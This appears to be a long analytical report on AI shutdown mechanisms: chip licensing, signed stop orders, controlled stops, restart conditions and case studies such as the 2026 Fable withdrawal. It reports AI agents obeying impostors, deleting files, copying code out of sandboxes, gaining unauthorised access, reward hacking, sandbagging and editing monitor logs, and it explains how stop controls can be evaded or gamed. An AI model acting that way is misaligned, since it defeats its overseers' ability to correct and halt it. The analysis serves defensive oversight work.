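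New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing what is already in use takes longer. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use doubles every ten months. If every chip made after a certain date had security blocks, and no old chips wore out, chips without the blocks would still provide half of the total after ten months and a quarter after twenty. A quarter of the world's AI computing power could be plenty for a dangerous system.

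### Objections to embedded off-switches

The blocks only carry out a decision. Petrie leaves open how an authoriser should decide whether to renew a licence, so a regulator would still need a trigger and a reliable sensor. In the basic design, a licence also covers any use of the chip, so the authoriser can't stop a self-modifying agent without stopping other work on the same hardware, such as weather forecasting.

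Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences only for particular model weights or approved workloads. Such licences would be especially useful against self-modification, because a model that had retrained itself would no longer match its licence. But an agent that rewrote its tools and kept its weights would still match a licence based on weights alone. A licence for the whole workload could cover the tools too, but the authoriser would then have to approve every legitimate edit.

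Licences can also be slow to expire. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't halt the chips. If an authoriser discovers a danger just after issuing a seven-day licence, the system can run for another week. If its capability grew by 5% a day, it would be 1.4 times as capable by the end of that week, or 3.6 times as capable at 20% a day. The week is only an estimate because the allowance falls with use rather than time, so a chip that stays powered on but does little work could keep its allowance for much longer.

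Chip owners also have reasons for concern. A faulty block could halt legitimate work, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the authoriser's keys would disable the chips permanently. To address the second problem, Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. Sending the random numbers also requires about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, which may worry operators who deliberately keep a data centre off the internet.

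Control of the keys is probably the hardest objection to answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that an authoriser could withhold licences from chips that end up in an unauthorised country. This would appeal to a government that wants to enforce export controls, but not to a country that would depend on that government's permission. Petrie's proposal to require several parties' approval would help if the parties included the countries that buy the chips. Those countries would also have to trust the hardware, so independent inspectors would need to examine the design and take apart a sample of finished chips.

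### Stop orders from impostors

An attacker may want to shut down a system that should keep running. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris", the name of the agent Ash's owner. Ash refused to cooperate in a channel where it had already dealt with the researcher, because it compared account numbers, which don't change with the display name. The researcher then opened a new private channel. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicion, so it accepted the name and obeyed an order to shut down. It also deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access.

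Putting the owner's account number in Ash's permanent instructions would have helped on Discord, but not on a service without fixed account numbers, or if an attacker could edit the instructions. Another researcher persuaded Ash to follow a shared "constitution" that the researcher could change at any time, then added a "security test day" on which agents should try to shut one another down. Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to shut it down. A compromised agent can therefore send false stop orders to other agents.

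Training models to obey every stop request would make this worse. The table compares how models responded in Biyani and colleagues' tests to fake requests hidden in files and to genuine ones on the same command-line tasks.

| Model | Genuine requests not obeyed, with signature check | Genuine requests not obeyed, without signature check | Fake requests obeyed, without signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
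| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that most often obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey fake ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to obeying all the genuine requests and none of the fake ones. Each model received only 32 fake requests, so small differences could be due to chance, but the gap between Qwen and Gemini is too large for that.

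A signature lets the receiver check who sent an order, so it can remove much of this conflict. Each order should also contain a number that the receiver accepts only once, as Petrie's licences do. Otherwise, an attacker could record a genuine order and send it again later. For an external switch, a separate program should check the signature and carry out the stop, so that the shutdown doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

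The check should be stricter when a false stop would do more harm. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator because stopping it is usually safe, although Perez notes that a needless stop can injure riders. A company might let any employee pause an agent that sorts invoices but require a signed order before anyone can stop one that controls a hospital's ventilation.

The Triton malware of 2017 gave attackers access to a plant's safety controllers, with which they could shut down a healthy plant or keep the controllers from responding to a real emergency. The malware stopped the plant by accident. If it had disabled the protection unnoticed instead, investigators might have learned of it only after an explosion. Controllers that accept new software only while a physical key is turned would make both attacks harder to carry out remotely, as long as staff don't leave the key turned.

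Expiring permissions also let an attacker stop the system by blocking its renewals, without forging anything. Petrie proposes backup routes for delivering licences, such as satellite links or storage devices carried to the data centre. Longer licences would give staff more time to use these routes, but would also let a dangerous system run for longer after a renewal is refused.

### Copies and successors elsewhere

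An external switch stops only the systems connected to it. DeepSeek publishes the weights of V4 Pro, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that DeepSeek can't switch off. Even when every operator wants to stop, the more copies there are, the less likely it is that all of them will be stopped. If twenty operators each have an independent 95% chance of stopping their own copy, the chance that all twenty stop is 36%.

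Security blocks could stop copies even if nobody knew where they were, as long as the copies ran on chips with the blocks. A successor running on older chips, or on chips from a manufacturer that left the blocks out, would not need a licence.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Off Switch" much more broadly, to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They favour building it before anyone needs it, but acknowledge that this would be difficult. Their open questions include which computers governments would have to monitor after a halt and how to secure model weights. They also expect companies to keep openly releasing highly capable models if regulation is light. Each release would add copies that anyone using the Off Switch would have to find.

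A single developer can at least try to prevent copies from leaving by treating an attempt to send weights outside the company, or to obtain computing power elsewhere, as a trigger. This is a realistic precaution, since IT之家 also reports that an OpenAI model copied source code out of a protected environment during training. The trigger has to act before the transfer finishes, because stopping the original afterwards won't stop the copy.

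## How a stop is carried out and when it ends

"Shut it down" can mean anything from ending one process to finding every copy of a model. These actions leave different things running, so designers have to specify which one the trigger starts.

| Act | What it stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Ending one process | The agent's current session | Scheduled jobs and other sessions |
| Cutting off tools and credentials | Access to the accounts and services that the operators know about | The agent itself, which may try another route |
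| Ending a training run | Further changes to the weights | Models already in use and saved copies of the partly trained one |
| Withdrawing a model from users | Outside use | The company's own use, including work on the next model |
| Stopping all copies and successors | Every version the operators can find | Versions they can't find |

Companies have mostly used the milder acts. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) describes a training pause, which doesn't by itself withdraw the models customers use. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. It paused internal work that lacked stronger security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but Perez points out that development continued.

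### Which version is the system

Suppose version 40 of a self-modifying agent meets a trigger condition while version 41 is half built, version 38 is running a job on a rented server, and a script that version 35 wrote restarts the agent every morning. Ending version 40's process leaves all three in place. It would be safer to define "the system" as every version descended from the last one people approved, plus any program those versions started. A vetoed California bill similarly covered every derivative under the developer's control.

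Returning to an earlier version counts as a stop only if that version is free of the fault. Suppose a fault passes to every later version, and the trigger has a 50% chance of catching each faulty version. Going back one version from the one caught removes the fault only half the time, while going back five removes it about 97% of the time but discards more good work.

Even a clean version may develop the fault again. If each new version has a 2% chance of developing it, there is a 64% chance that it will return within 50 versions. The developers therefore also have to change whatever produced it. Perez mentions two delays at Anthropic that illustrate the difference between removing a fault and dealing with its source. In February the company rolled back the training of its model Mythos Preview after discovering reward hacking, which means earning rewards in ways the developers didn't intend.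 A rollback removes what a model has learned. In April the company froze some of the environments in which its models train, and a freeze like this stops the tasks that may be teaching a model the fault.

### Escalators, process plants, railways and agents

Perez distinguishes four patterns of stopping. The simplest is that of an escalator, which anyone can stop by pressing a button. When there was no emergency, Washington's transit authority used a gentler "glide stop" of up to 1.5 metres. Even an abrupt stop is usually safe, because the danger usually ends when the steps stop moving, and people can then use the escalator as a staircase.

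In a process plant, the running equipment may keep the danger under control. If a reactor loses its cooling while chemicals are still reacting, heat and pressure can build up until the vessel bursts. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. Even when a US court halts work because of an imminent danger, the law allows the work to be stopped "in a safe and orderly manner".

On a railway, a stopped train endangers the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. Today, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver but doesn't stop the train, so the driver can continue to a platform where people can get out safely.

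An AI agent can be hard to stop because a service may depend on its work, several companies may control its parts, and the agent may act to get around the stop. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model's output, the connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. None is enough alone. If the model stops answering, the agent's program may still carry out commands already received. If someone shuts down the program's server, the program can start again elsewhere. No intervention can recall an email already sent or reverse a payment that has gone through.

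### Immediate and controlled stops

Machinery standards define three categories of stop, as summarised by Schneider Electric. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, so it is uncontrolled. A category 1 stop is controlled, and keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest, then removes it. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but leaves the power on afterwards.

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as possible in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it stands still. Killing a program is like a category 0 stop. If a program is killed while moving money between two accounts, it may have taken the money from one but not yet paid it into the other. A controlled stop would let it finish the transfer.

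*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems compliant with their rules, sets out stages for stopping a system. The system first slows down and loses some of its autonomy. It then finishes its current action at a safe point, such as by returning a patient to a supported position or setting down a load. If it can't hand over control in time, it makes a controlled stop. A breach of the most important safety limits may require an immediate stop at any point.

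This sequence suits a faulty machine better than an agent that may be resisting, because an agent that takes ten actions a second can take 300 more during a 30-second controlled stop. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) suggests blocking the risky behaviour immediately but defining separately for each sector how physical operations reach a safe state. In practice, operators could cut off the agent's powers at once and have other software wind down whatever depends on the agent.

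They also need to know what is keeping the stopped system safe. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes, so it also relied on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it off, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. A similar mistake with an AI system might be to switch off a server that runs both the agent and the software blocking the agent's internet access.

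### Choosing where to intervene

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes possible interventions in hardware, networks and software. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and can block a single network address or cut the connections between many. In software, a company can restrict access to a model or block the program that connects the model to its tools. The organisation able to intervene may not be the one that developed the AI.

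Their rule is to match the stop to the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, blocking an address or restricting access may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, authorities may need several broader measures at once. Before ordering a stop, they should ask where the incident is coming from, which intervention will halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

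A more disruptive stop can be the better choice when the least disruptive one might fail. Suppose a narrow stop causes 1 unit of harm and works 80% of the time, while a broad one causes 20 units and works 99% of the time. If operators can act only once, the broad stop is better whenever failure would cause more than 100 units of further harm. The narrow stop is better if its failure would be obvious and operators could still try the broad one.

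Limiting the connections in a data centre may also be an option as an intermediate measure. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists such limits among the possible controls. Large training runs need many chips to exchange data quickly, so the limits could obstruct the training of a successor while letting smaller jobs continue.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks cutting the electricity last of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. Operators would first try monitoring, revoking credentials, shutting down the model, closing the facility and cutting its network connections. Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may also fail, although cutting the power seems the most certain method, because backup power could keep the data centre running, as happened in two recent events.

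Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, is more optimistic about local stops. He says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that a global one is almost impossible. These views are compatible, because an operator who knows where the system is and controls the building can easily unplug a cable, while a government may lack both that knowledge and that control.

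### A coding agent that runs a live service

Suppose a coding agent improves its own program every night and also handles bookings for a chain of clinics. At 02:14 it tries to edit its monitor's logs, which trips a trigger. A small program on a separate computer, the stop controller, begins the shutdown:

1. The controller cancels the credentials that let the agent change its code, train models, rent computers or send data out. It also suspends the agent's process, which stops the agent from acting but preserves its working memory.
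2. It sends new booking requests to a simple backup program that can make and cancel appointments but can't rearrange the timetable. If that fails, receptionists use a timetable printed the evening before.
3. It copies the logs, the working memory, the code and weights of each version, and a list of scheduled jobs to storage that the agent has never been able to change.
4. Staff complete or reverse half-made bookings and cancel the agent's scheduled jobs.
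5. They look for other versions in the hosting company's records, which are more trustworthy than the agent's own, and stop each one they find.
6. They end the suspended process, then watch for attempts to use the cancelled credentials, unexplained network traffic and new computing charges.

The controller revokes the credentials first because they give the agent most of its power to do harm. It copies the evidence before ending the process because the contents of working memory would otherwise be lost. Perez warns that cutting the power could also destroy or corrupt the logs. But if the agent were sending its weights out and the controller couldn't block the transfer, the controller should cut the power immediately, even though evidence and some bookings would be lost.

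An earlier version of the agent is a risky backup because it might share the fault. Perez recommends that essential services be able to maintain a defined minimum instead of normal service, and doing this without AI avoids the shared fault. For the clinics, the minimum might be handling urgent appointments and cancellations. Staff should also rehearse the switch to the backup.

None of these steps can restore a patient record that the agent has erased, so Perez proposes a delay before certain actions become irreversible, such as a period during which deleted files can be recovered. The delay has to be longer than the time it usually takes to notice a problem.

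The agent's attempt to edit its monitor's logs is clear enough to justify an automatic stop, but a vaguer sign could first trigger an alert with a time limit. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the activity automatically if staff can't resolve the alert within another 30 minutes. This default is sensible because the system won't keep running just because staff are asleep or undecided. But an agent that changes itself once a minute could make 30 changes before the pause, so the controller should suspend self-modification as soon as the alert goes out.

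The clinics also need a record of the stop. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* proposes recording the rule that triggered the stop, the action the system was about to take, and the times at which the mechanism detected the problem, blocked the action and reached a safe state. If the controller blocked the agent at 02:14 but the bookings weren't in order until 02:50, staff would know to work on shortening that 36-minute delay. The record would also name the people who reviewed the incident and approved a restart.

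### What must happen before a restart

Designers should write the restart conditions when they set the trigger, because once the system has stopped, everyone who needs it will want it back. Aviation provides a good model. After two crashes, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 without setting a date for its return. The regulator lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. Perez notes that the return depended on evidence that the risk was gone, not on completing the accident investigation.

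Investigators should first use the preserved evidence to reproduce the booking agent's attempt to edit the logs, then show that the correction prevents it in both the original situation and similar ones. They also need to confirm that the trigger, sensor and switch still work, that nobody has loosened the limit to make the restart easier, and that no other version of the agent is running.

The cause of an incident may lie outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had reached the internet because another organisation's test environment was misconfigured. Retraining them without correcting the environment would have left the same route open.

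The engineers who run the agent can gather this evidence, but whoever approves the restart should be independent of them and able to check the analysis without relying on the agent or a closely related model. Perez points out that Anthropic anticipates in its safety policy that AI systems may do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be good at obscuring evidence.

Restarting a system without explaining why it was stopped gives a dangerous system another try. Suppose a trigger catches 90% of a system's attempts to do something dangerous, and operators restart the system unchanged after every stop. The system then has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If a self-improvement loop discards versions that set off the trigger and builds on the rest, it favours versions that are harmless, but also versions that hide harm well.

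Sometimes investigators won't find a cause, perhaps because the trip was false and left no trace. Keeping the agent off forever would be excessive if the cause was only a faulty sensor. A reasonable compromise is to restart an earlier version with self-modification disabled and fewer permissions, and to treat a second unexplained trip as grounds for retiring that line of versions.

After a successful investigation, the system should also return gradually, as when Anthropic restored access to its withdrawn model Claude Fable 5 in stages in June 2026. The booking agent could handle appointments for a week before it is allowed to edit its tools again, and wait longer before it can edit its main program. Unlike a corrected aircraft, which keeps the design the regulator approved, the agent may change again on its first night back in service. The approval should therefore cover only the version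 investigators tested, and each later version should need its own.

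## Whether an undefined or unused switch protects anyone

A shutdown procedure helps only once a person or an automatic rule has decided to start it. A switch can still offer some protection if the company that installed it never settles what would make it press the switch, but that protection has real weaknesses.

### The argument

1. A safeguard reduces harm only if it acts in time.
2. A shutdown switch acts only if someone recognises the danger, someone entitled to stop the system is willing to do so, and the switch works.
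3. If nobody has defined a trigger, people have to decide during the emergency what is dangerous enough to justify a stop.
4. The people deciding often gain from keeping the system running.
5. Therefore, a switch without a defined trigger gives no real protection.

The first premise needs a small correction, because a late stop can still limit further harm. The second is close to a definition, as long as "someone" can include a sensor or an automatic rule. The third only restates what "undefined" means. The fourth is a claim about people that is true of many companies but not of everyone who might stop an AI system.

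Even if all four premises are true, "no real protection" doesn't follow, because people who have to improvise and would rather continue still sometimes stop a system in time. The argument needs another premise, that they never or almost never do.

### Three faults

The argument is about switches with no defined trigger, but a switch can also fail because it isn't armed or because nobody uses it, and each fault needs a different repair.

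Suppose a company runs a self-improving coding agent and has a working shutdown switch, but hasn't decided what would justify using it. The company needs to write down a trigger.

A switch is armed when it is installed, connected, tested and controlled by someone authorized to use it. Even a precise threshold in the company's safety policy would not help if there were no tested way to stop the agent, or if the only engineer on duty at night were not allowed to stop it.

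Finally, the agent might cross the threshold while an engineer with a working switch and full authority does nothing. The company then needs training, better incentives or an automatic stop. A switch that nobody has ever pressed isn't necessarily a sign of this failure, since the agent may never have crossed the threshold.

### Protection as a product

The chance that a switch prevents a given harm is a product of four probabilities:

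protection = P(recognised) × P(decided, if recognised) × P(works, if decided) × P(in time, if it works).

Suppose people recognise 90% of dangers and decide to stop the system in half of those cases. The switch works 90% of the time, and when it works, it stops the system early enough to prevent harm 60% of the time. Overall, the switch prevents harm in only about 24% of cases (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6), even though it is 90% reliable when used.

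| Situation | Recognised | Decided | Works | In time | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Perfectly reliable switch | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Defined trigger that people obey promptly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Nobody entitled to decide | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

These figures are invented, but they show why engineering work on the switch alone may achieve little. If any factor is zero, so is the protection. An undefined trigger makes a decision slower and less likely but not usually impossible, so it lowers the product without reducing it to zero.

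The probabilities also affect one another. Danger is easiest to recognise after the damage has begun, so an operator who waits for clear evidence will recognise more dangers but stop fewer of them in time.

### Stops in recorded AI incidents

Perez provides the broadest evidence on how often people stop harmful AI systems. The study used 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident separately, and Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance. Excluding cases in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213 incidents. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80%.

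| Why there was no stop | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| The technology existed, but nobody had the authority to carry out or require a stop | 506 |
| Someone would have had to build the technology first | 126 |

The first row roughly matches an armed switch that nobody used, and the other two match a switch that wasn't armed. Perez didn't record whether anyone had defined a trigger beforehand, so the study can't show how much difference a defined trigger makes.

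The 80% figure also doesn't measure how often shutdown switches fail, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to make the news. The rules for counting a stop were also strict. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and later resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the case counts as no stop because the harm was already complete.

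The reasons in the table are less certain than the total. The two models' answers matched in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases where the answers had matched, and changed five. The number in the second row is large partly because of a decision to treat deepfakes and similar material as a legal problem rather than a technical one.

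Among 35 incidents in which an autonomous system had no stop but could have had one, 30 lacked the technical means to stop the system. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, so they offer little guidance on self-modifying programs.

The 241 stops are evidence against the strong conclusion. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The other 209 came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers. Microsoft, for instance, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages. Companies may often gain from keeping a product running, but they sometimes stop it themselves.

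### A clear trigger that pilots ignore

Airline pilots call off the landing (a "go-around") in only about 3% of unstable approaches, although they have defined triggers, working controls and the authority to do so. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, investigated why.

A survey asked pilots about approaches they remembered. Many who had continued an unstable approach thought their company's criteria were unrealistic, and fewer than half expected a reprimand for landing. Among pilots who had gone around instead of landing, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who had landed. Managers were generally doing little about the problem.

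Some unstable approaches carry little risk, so the 3% figure doesn't mean that pilots ignore 97% of serious dangers. Go-arounds have risks too, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in about one in ten of them. The surveys also relied on pilots' memories, and pilots who had landed safely may have criticised the rule partly to justify breaking it.

Even so, the study shows that defining a trigger isn't enough if nobody objects when people ignore it. Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts where airlines can install them, and want managers to set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. An AI company could similarly review every case where staff overrode a trigger, including those that ended well.

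### One escalator, two accidents

Riders on an escalator near Boston passed a trapped man for over twenty minutes. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. The danger was visible and anyone could have pressed the stop button, but none of these riders decided to.

After his death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use emergency buttons. Perez recounts that in July 2026 the same escalator trapped a woman and was stopped within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign worked, because the riders were different and news coverage of the first death may have taught people as much as the campaign did. But the comparison suggests that people can become much quicker to use a switch without any change to the switch.

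For an AI system, the equivalent is a drill in which staff actually stop the system. An engineer who has never stopped it may worry about breaking something or exceeding their authority, and a drill can resolve both concerns before an emergency.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

When a trading program malfunctioned at the brokerage firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, the firm had warnings, a numerical limit and staff watching the screens, but no rule for disconnecting the program. The SEC, a US financial regulator, describes the incident in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

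When Knight installed new code on eight servers, a technician missed one. That server still held a function the firm had stopped using in 2003, and a later change had disconnected the function from the counter that tracked when an order was complete. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

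The first failure was that Knight's staff didn't recognize the error. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Senior staff noticed a large position building in one account after the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block further orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so the person watching had to know it already.

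Staff then looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. Disconnecting the program first would have given them time to find the cause. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

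Knight already shut down some trading strategies elsewhere in the firm automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, so automatic shutdown was neither new nor impractical. This is a single case that the regulator examined because it ended badly, so it can't show how often improvised stops succeed. But it does show that a fast system can do most of its damage while competent people are still working out what is wrong.

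### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government stopped two Anthropic models in June 2026 without any agreed threshold for doing so. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A limited group of trusted organisations received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to defend computer systems. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable's extra safeguards were meant to keep that ability from the public.

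On Thursday evening, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the concern (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, and that the caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from every customer.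 By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

The government used export-control law, which it had never before enforced to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but finds it far from clear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The letter cited an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use and threatened criminal and civil penalties, Gizmodo reports. The official in charge of export controls later told a House hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

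#### The government's account

Officials blamed Anthropic's response as much as the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of failing to take the request for a fix seriously. Sources also told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

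Rozenshtein summarises a similar account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after the company refused. One source told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

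#### Anthropic's account

Anthropic denied that the danger justified a recall. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the bypass had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases of advanced models. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

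Anthropic still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Its later tests, reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), supported its view of the bypass. In one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, but other researchers could check these results.

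#### How the stop ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

#### What a threshold would have changed

Officials acted within about a day of Amazon's call, and users lost access less than five hours after the letter arrived. This shows that a switch can work without a defined trigger.

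It is harder to say whether the stop protected anyone, because the two sides still disagreed about whether there was a serious danger. The government prevented attacks if Sacks was right, but if Anthropic was right, this was a false trip that cut off its customers for more than two weeks.

A written threshold would have helped people know which facts to look for, though it wouldn't have settled all of them. If the rule had been that a bypass justifies withdrawal only when it gives users a dangerous ability they can't get from another public model, officials would have known to try the same request on other models first. Anthropic had already made that comparison by Friday evening, so it needn't have caused a long delay.

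The episode only partly supports the premise about people who gain from continuing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, raised the alarm, and the government, which made the final decision, was already in a dispute with the company over military uses of its models. An undefined trigger therefore leaves room for bad reasons to stop a model as well as bad reasons to keep it running.

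The government's order was also poorly suited to stopping a self-improving system. It barred foreigners from using the models but not Anthropic's American staff, who could still have used them to help build the next model. Representative Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, objects that the government had no defined risk thresholds and no measures between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

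Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. These scores would make disagreements more precise, but they would become a trigger only once someone decided who assigns them and which response each score requires.

### Discretion and dangers nobody foresaw

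Supporters of an undefined switch can rightly reply that no list of triggers covers every danger, so someone needs the discretion to stop a system on other grounds. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi accepts such a discretionary power even though he thinks the government used it badly in June. He argues that the White House must be able to take a model offline for a good reason, and that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable when asked.

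But discretion can supplement written triggers rather than replace them. Suppose designers have foreseen 70% of the dangers, and the earlier figures of 0.66 and 0.24 apply to written triggers and discretion respectively. Discretion alone gives 24% protection, and written triggers alone give 0.7 × 0.66, or about 46%. Using discretion for the remaining dangers raises the total to about 53%.

Staff may assume that a system is safe until a trigger trips, so written triggers could make them less alert to other dangers. In the worst case, they would miss every danger that nobody had foreseen. Protection would then be 46%, still better than discretion alone. On these figures, the triggers would do more harm than good only if designers had foreseen fewer than about 37% of the dangers.

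Blajev and Curtis suggest a useful way to combine rules with judgement. A company might require a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, but let the crew agree before descending to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway. The crew would then be using their judgement within the company's limits and before the pressure of the landing. Developers could likewise agree before a training run which thresholds they may relax, by how much and on whose approval.

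### Gaming a published trigger

People, and possibly the AI system, can learn from a published trigger what to avoid. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Perez also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to hide an ability unless given a secret password. A developer close to a capability limit might be tempted to choose tests on which its model does badly, and a capable model might underperform without being asked.

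Keeping the whole trigger secret would make the tests harder to game, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether a company had obeyed it. It would be better to publish the limit and the required response, and keep only the exact test questions and times secret. Evaluators can also compare test results with the system's behavior in ordinary use, as researchers did when they measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road. Because the limit was public, they could show that the cars exceeded it.

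An undefined trigger can be gamed too, since a company can argue during an emergency that the event isn't serious enough to justify a shutdown. A persuasive AI system could do the same. This may be easier than cheating on a test, because nobody has committed to a standard the argument must meet.

### The value of having the option

An undefined switch is usually better than no switch, because someone can still use it. In June the government could act the same day because Anthropic could cut off its users. If the weights had been freely available for download, a letter to Anthropic would not have stopped the downloaded copies.

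The possibility of a stop can also change companies' behaviour without anyone using the switch. Perez reports that later in June OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6, under protest, at the government's request, which was backed only by voluntary agreements. The action against Anthropic may have made OpenAI more willing to agree, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. But when the threshold is undefined, companies have as much reason to stay on good terms with officials as to make their models safer.

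A switch can also do harm if people rely on it too much. A switch that prevents 24% of harms leaves 76%, so the benefit would disappear if having it led a company to run systems about a third riskier than before. None of these cases measures whether companies respond this way, but the possibility is a good reason not to describe an untested switch as proof that a system is under control.

### When the strong conclusion holds

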